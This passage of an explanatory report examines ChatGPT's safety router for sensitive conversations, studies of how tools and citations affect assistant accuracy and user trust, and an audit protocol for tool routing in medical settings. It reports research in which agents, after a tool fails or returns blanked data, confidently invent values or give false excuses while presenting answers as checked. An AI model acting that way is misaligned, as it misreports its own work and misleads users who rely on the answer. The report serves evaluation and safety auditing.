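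Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that the system works message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress.

Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and found that harmless messages also triggered the switch to a safety model. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a safety model. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.) The exchanges all came from one person's chats, so they are weak evidence about the system as a whole.

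Some false alarms are unavoidable, though. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would switch about 10,400 messages in every million. Only 450 of those would be real cases, so nearly everyone who noticed a switch wouldn't have needed it.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, as good as the reasoning model at handling conversations with distressed users. The router then began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. The Decoder reported that in December OpenAI removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans, which also ended the routing of distressed users to special models. OpenAI justified the removal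 by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Gizmodo described it as a way to save money.

By May 2026 OpenAI was emphasising a different method. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice risk that builds up over a conversation, and giving it short notes about earlier chats when there is a serious safety concern. The announcement doesn't mention routing. The release notes up to 18 August 2026 record no further change to how sensitive messages are routed, so it's unclear from them whether ChatGPT still switches models for people on the more expensive plans.

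### Why the router's effect is hard to isolate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI attributes the fall to the October update of the default model rather than to rerouting, which it lists as a separate measure. Only the figure for self-harm, a 65% fall, also reflects "additional safeguards", and OpenAI doesn't say how much they contributed.

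The more detailed results are also about the model, tested without a router. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the default model on the same difficult conversations. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% for those about emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models were handling badly, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users got a poor reply.

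After the October update, the router sent sensitive messages to the default model, so routing could help only people who had chosen another model, such as GPT-4o. Comparing all of ChatGPT before and after October therefore mixes the effect of routing on this small group with the effect of a better default model on everyone else.

A fairer test would have both models answer each of a set of messages the router had flagged. Clinicians could then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test could use stored messages, so no user would have to receive the worse answer. It would need several graders per answer, since OpenAI's experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. It would also need a random sample of unflagged messages, to find people in distress whom the detector had missed. OpenAI's announcements include neither the blind comparison nor the check of unflagged messages.

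Outsiders can test the finished product but can't switch off one part of it. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. Some protections held up, others failed and some got worse. OpenAI had promised to notify parents about dangerous chats, but no alert arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. The institute's worry about false confidence is reasonable, because a parent who expects an alert may watch less closely than one who expects none.

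### The same model with and without tools

Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems by keeping the model fixed and changing only its tools. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school maths problems, with and without a calculator. Most versions of the problems contained distracting extra text. The researchers also tested the models on questions that required several facts, with tools for searching the supplied text. The results below are for GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and the figures for repairs and flips are derived from the paper's breakdown of errors.

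| | Right without tools | Right with tools | Repairs | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 2,500 problems | 90.7% | 76.6% | 55 | 408 |
| Factual questions, about 1,785 | 87.1% | 86.4% | 79 | 90 |

On maths, the calculator did far more harm than good. The tools changed whether the answer was right on about 169 factual questions, even though accuracy on those questions overall fell by less than one percentage point.

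To find out where the losses came from, the researchers added the parts of the tool system one at a time. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to write in the format used for tool calls lowered its maths score by 4 points. Adding a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful lowered it by another 38 points, and replacing the dummy with a working calculator recovered 28. The researchers call the loss from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax". The 38 points probably overstate this loss, since the lack of a useful result may cause errors that a real tool wouldn't. But even when the calculator always returned the correct final answer, the model scored 82%, well below its score without tools.

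The gap was slightly wider on the original problems (93.2% without tools and 75.4% with them), so distracting text doesn't explain it. A better explanation is that the model hardly needed the calculator. Of the 780 problems it solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy, it could solve 744 with no tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found a similar overlap for two systems that use tools to analyse images. Of the problems they solved with tools, 93.2% and 96.0% were also solvable in at least one setting without them. These are small or older models, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current assistants. A builder should still check that a tool is needed before crediting it with right answers.

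Accuracy alone can't show whether the dangerous errors disappear. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 34 models and 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay if someone acted on them. The researchers called an error dangerously overconfident if the model chose one of these options and gave nearly the same answer each time they repeated the question.

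| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from several rounds of search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A passage written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search was the more accurate of the two realistic methods. It also produced fewer high-risk errors than using no documents, but the overconfident ones stayed at 8.0% of all answers, so their share of high-risk errors rose from about 67% to 78%. The search had mostly removed low-confidence errors, which a confidence check might have caught anyway. Overconfident errors became more common for 18 of the 34 models. The simpler search was safer on both measures of danger, but a builder who looked only at accuracy would choose the multi-step one.

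The differences between the two searches are small. On 200 questions, 0.7 percentage points is between one and two high-risk errors per model. The clinician's passage shows how much good evidence can help, but the clinician knew the right answer when writing it, so no real search will match it. "Confidence" here means consistency between runs, which users never see.

The study also found many shared errors. On the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when they had no documents. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong option, an error that a vote can't detect, on 5.9% of questions without documents and 6.5% with a single search.

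### Whether citations make wrong answers more convincing

The invented example assumed that users catch far fewer errors when a tool backs the answer. Automation bias gives some reason to expect this. Experiments on citations provide more direct evidence, though some of their results conflict.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. People trusted an answer more when it came with links, and broken, invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Participants rated how much they trusted the text, so the study doesn't measure how many wrong answers they would have caught.

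People rarely check the sources an AI assistant cites. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 participants ask ChatGPT whatever they liked and attached no citations, one or five to the answers. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more, and five raised it no more than one. Participants checked a citation on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even counting hovering the mouse over the citation number as a check, so few would have noticed that a source was about something else.

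Participants trusted an answer less when they had checked it. This could be because checking exposes problems, or because people check answers they already doubt.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counter-evidence. In its experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Clickable sources made them more likely to accept its right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones, while written explanations made them more likely to accept both. If users in the invented example responded to sources this way, they would catch more than half of the tool-backed errors, so routing would both reduce the number of errors and help users catch those that remained.

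The participants in that experiment had a question to get right and real sources to consult, which probably explains much of the difference. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a consistent result. Citations that opened the steps of a data analysis made people rate wrong claims as less accurate than they did when shown computer code or no explanation. A citation seems to help when it leads quickly to something that can contradict the answer, but one that only shows that a source exists may just make people trust the answer more.

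In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already had more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources didn't predict how accurate it was, so users can't judge an answer by how many links it has.

No one has published field data on how many dangerous errors tools remove from or add to the answers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or how often users catch the errors that remain. The Penda trial in Nairobi comes closest, but it tested whether an AI adviser helped clinicians and didn't compare the adviser's answers with and without tools. Builders will therefore have to measure the net effect of routing themselves.

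### Running the audit

The audit can take its cases, right answers and severity weights from the test protocol described earlier. It should also include questions that need no tool and some that should go to a person. It runs the same cases in four conditions and tests how people react to the answers.

1. **Without tools.** The builder should run this condition at least twice, because an assistant's answers vary. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on tasks that took several tool calls, and two runs with nothing wrong ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Comparing the two runs shows how many apparent repairs and flips are chance.

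2. **With working tools.** Comparing this run with the first gives the repairs and harmful flips. If the answer is wrong both times, the log shows whether the tool was wrong too (a shared error) or the assistant ignored a correct result. If the clinicians who wrote the answer key wanted a tool or a person and the assistant used neither, the case is a missed consultation, even if the answer happened to be right.

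3. **With a tool that fails.** The tool should sometimes return an error message and sometimes report success with empty, cut-off or unreadable data. The number to count is unreported failures, meaning answers that read as though the lookup had worked. An answer can be correct and still belong here, because the user will think that someone checked it.

4. **With a tool that returns a wrong answer.** The error should be plausible, such as last year's label. The builder then multiplies the share of answers that flip by how often the live tool is wrong. If wrong results flip 40% of answers and the tool is wrong in 1% of calls, it causes about four flips per 1,000 calls.

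5. **With people reading the answers.** Reruns can't show what users catch. Volunteers can read a mixture of right and wrong answers, some with the tool's citations and some without, and decide which they would act on. This gives the two catch rates in the formula, along with the number of right answers that people reject. Patients who are seeking help shouldn't be the test subjects.

Builders are most likely to skip the test with a failing tool, but published results suggest that skipping it would be a mistake. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently making something up. The rate was highest with partial data, at up to 38%. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a value or gave a false excuse when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, the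 model did one or the other 45.3% of the time.

Instructing the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software can also read that line and record the failure. The instruction is unlikely to help as much with plausible wrong numbers. Kraishan's agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%, and they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Telling them to check each result made no difference.

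Separate counts matter because systems with similar scores can need different fixes. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in medicine and four other fields. The best model used its tools correctly 86.3% of the time. Two models of about the same size differed by 89 percentage points on questions that needed no tool, because one called a tool almost regardless of the question.

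Whether the tools help also depends on how severe the errors are. In the invented example, the 35 repairs outweigh the 15 flips if all errors are equally bad. But if the average flip does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as the average repair prevents, the tools do net harm, even if nobody's trust changes.

Finally, the builder should report every count by route. The 1,000 answers in the example might break down like this:

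| Route | Answers | Errors without tools | Repairs | Flips | Errors left | Got through before | Get through now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels | 400 | 30 | 22 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Triage tool | 250 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 7 | 15 |
| Literature search | 350 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 32 |

The drug labels clearly work. The literature search removes five errors, but users check less, so slightly more get through. The triage tool adds errors on the questions where a mistake is most likely to kill someone. Without it, there would be 35 errors instead of 40, and only about 24 would get through. A builder who saw only the total would miss this and might abandon the drug labels along with the triage tool.

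### What to log

The audit covers a fixed set of cases, and a live system will meet others. For each answer, the log should record:

- the versions of the model, the router and each tool
- the route, and the rule or score that led to it
- the tools that were available, including any that the assistant didn't call
- the exact inputs to each call, the raw result and the date of the data behind it
- whether the call worked, failed or came back empty, and whether the answer mentioned a failure
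- the final answer, the sources it displayed and whether the user opened them

The router should record its decision even when it leaves a message with the general assistant, so that clinicians can review a random sample of those messages for missed consultations. If a person in crisis gets a bad reply, the log should also show which model wrote it, since the person may not know.

These logs contain some of the most private things people type. The builder should remove names where possible, restrict who can read the logs, and delete them after the review.

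### What to tell the user

ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch. With a small label on the message, other users would know too. For someone in distress, the label should go below the reply, because a prominent notice about a change of model could feel like a rejection.

Users, like doctors, need to know about failed lookups, old sources, important disagreements and missing information, but they don't need a full list of tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) recommends that tools report their limits in machine-readable form, so that the limits are included in the final answer. For example, a database that leaves out herbal remedies should report that with every result.

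General warnings are less useful than specific ones. Li and Aral found that colouring text by the AI's confidence made people trust it less, even where the colour signalled high confidence. A specific warning gives users something to do. For example, if the assistant couldn't open the medication list of the man with the clarithromycin prescription, it could write: "I checked the current label for clarithromycin, but I couldn't open your medication list. Don't take the first dose until you or your pharmacist has checked it against everything you take, especially simvastatin."
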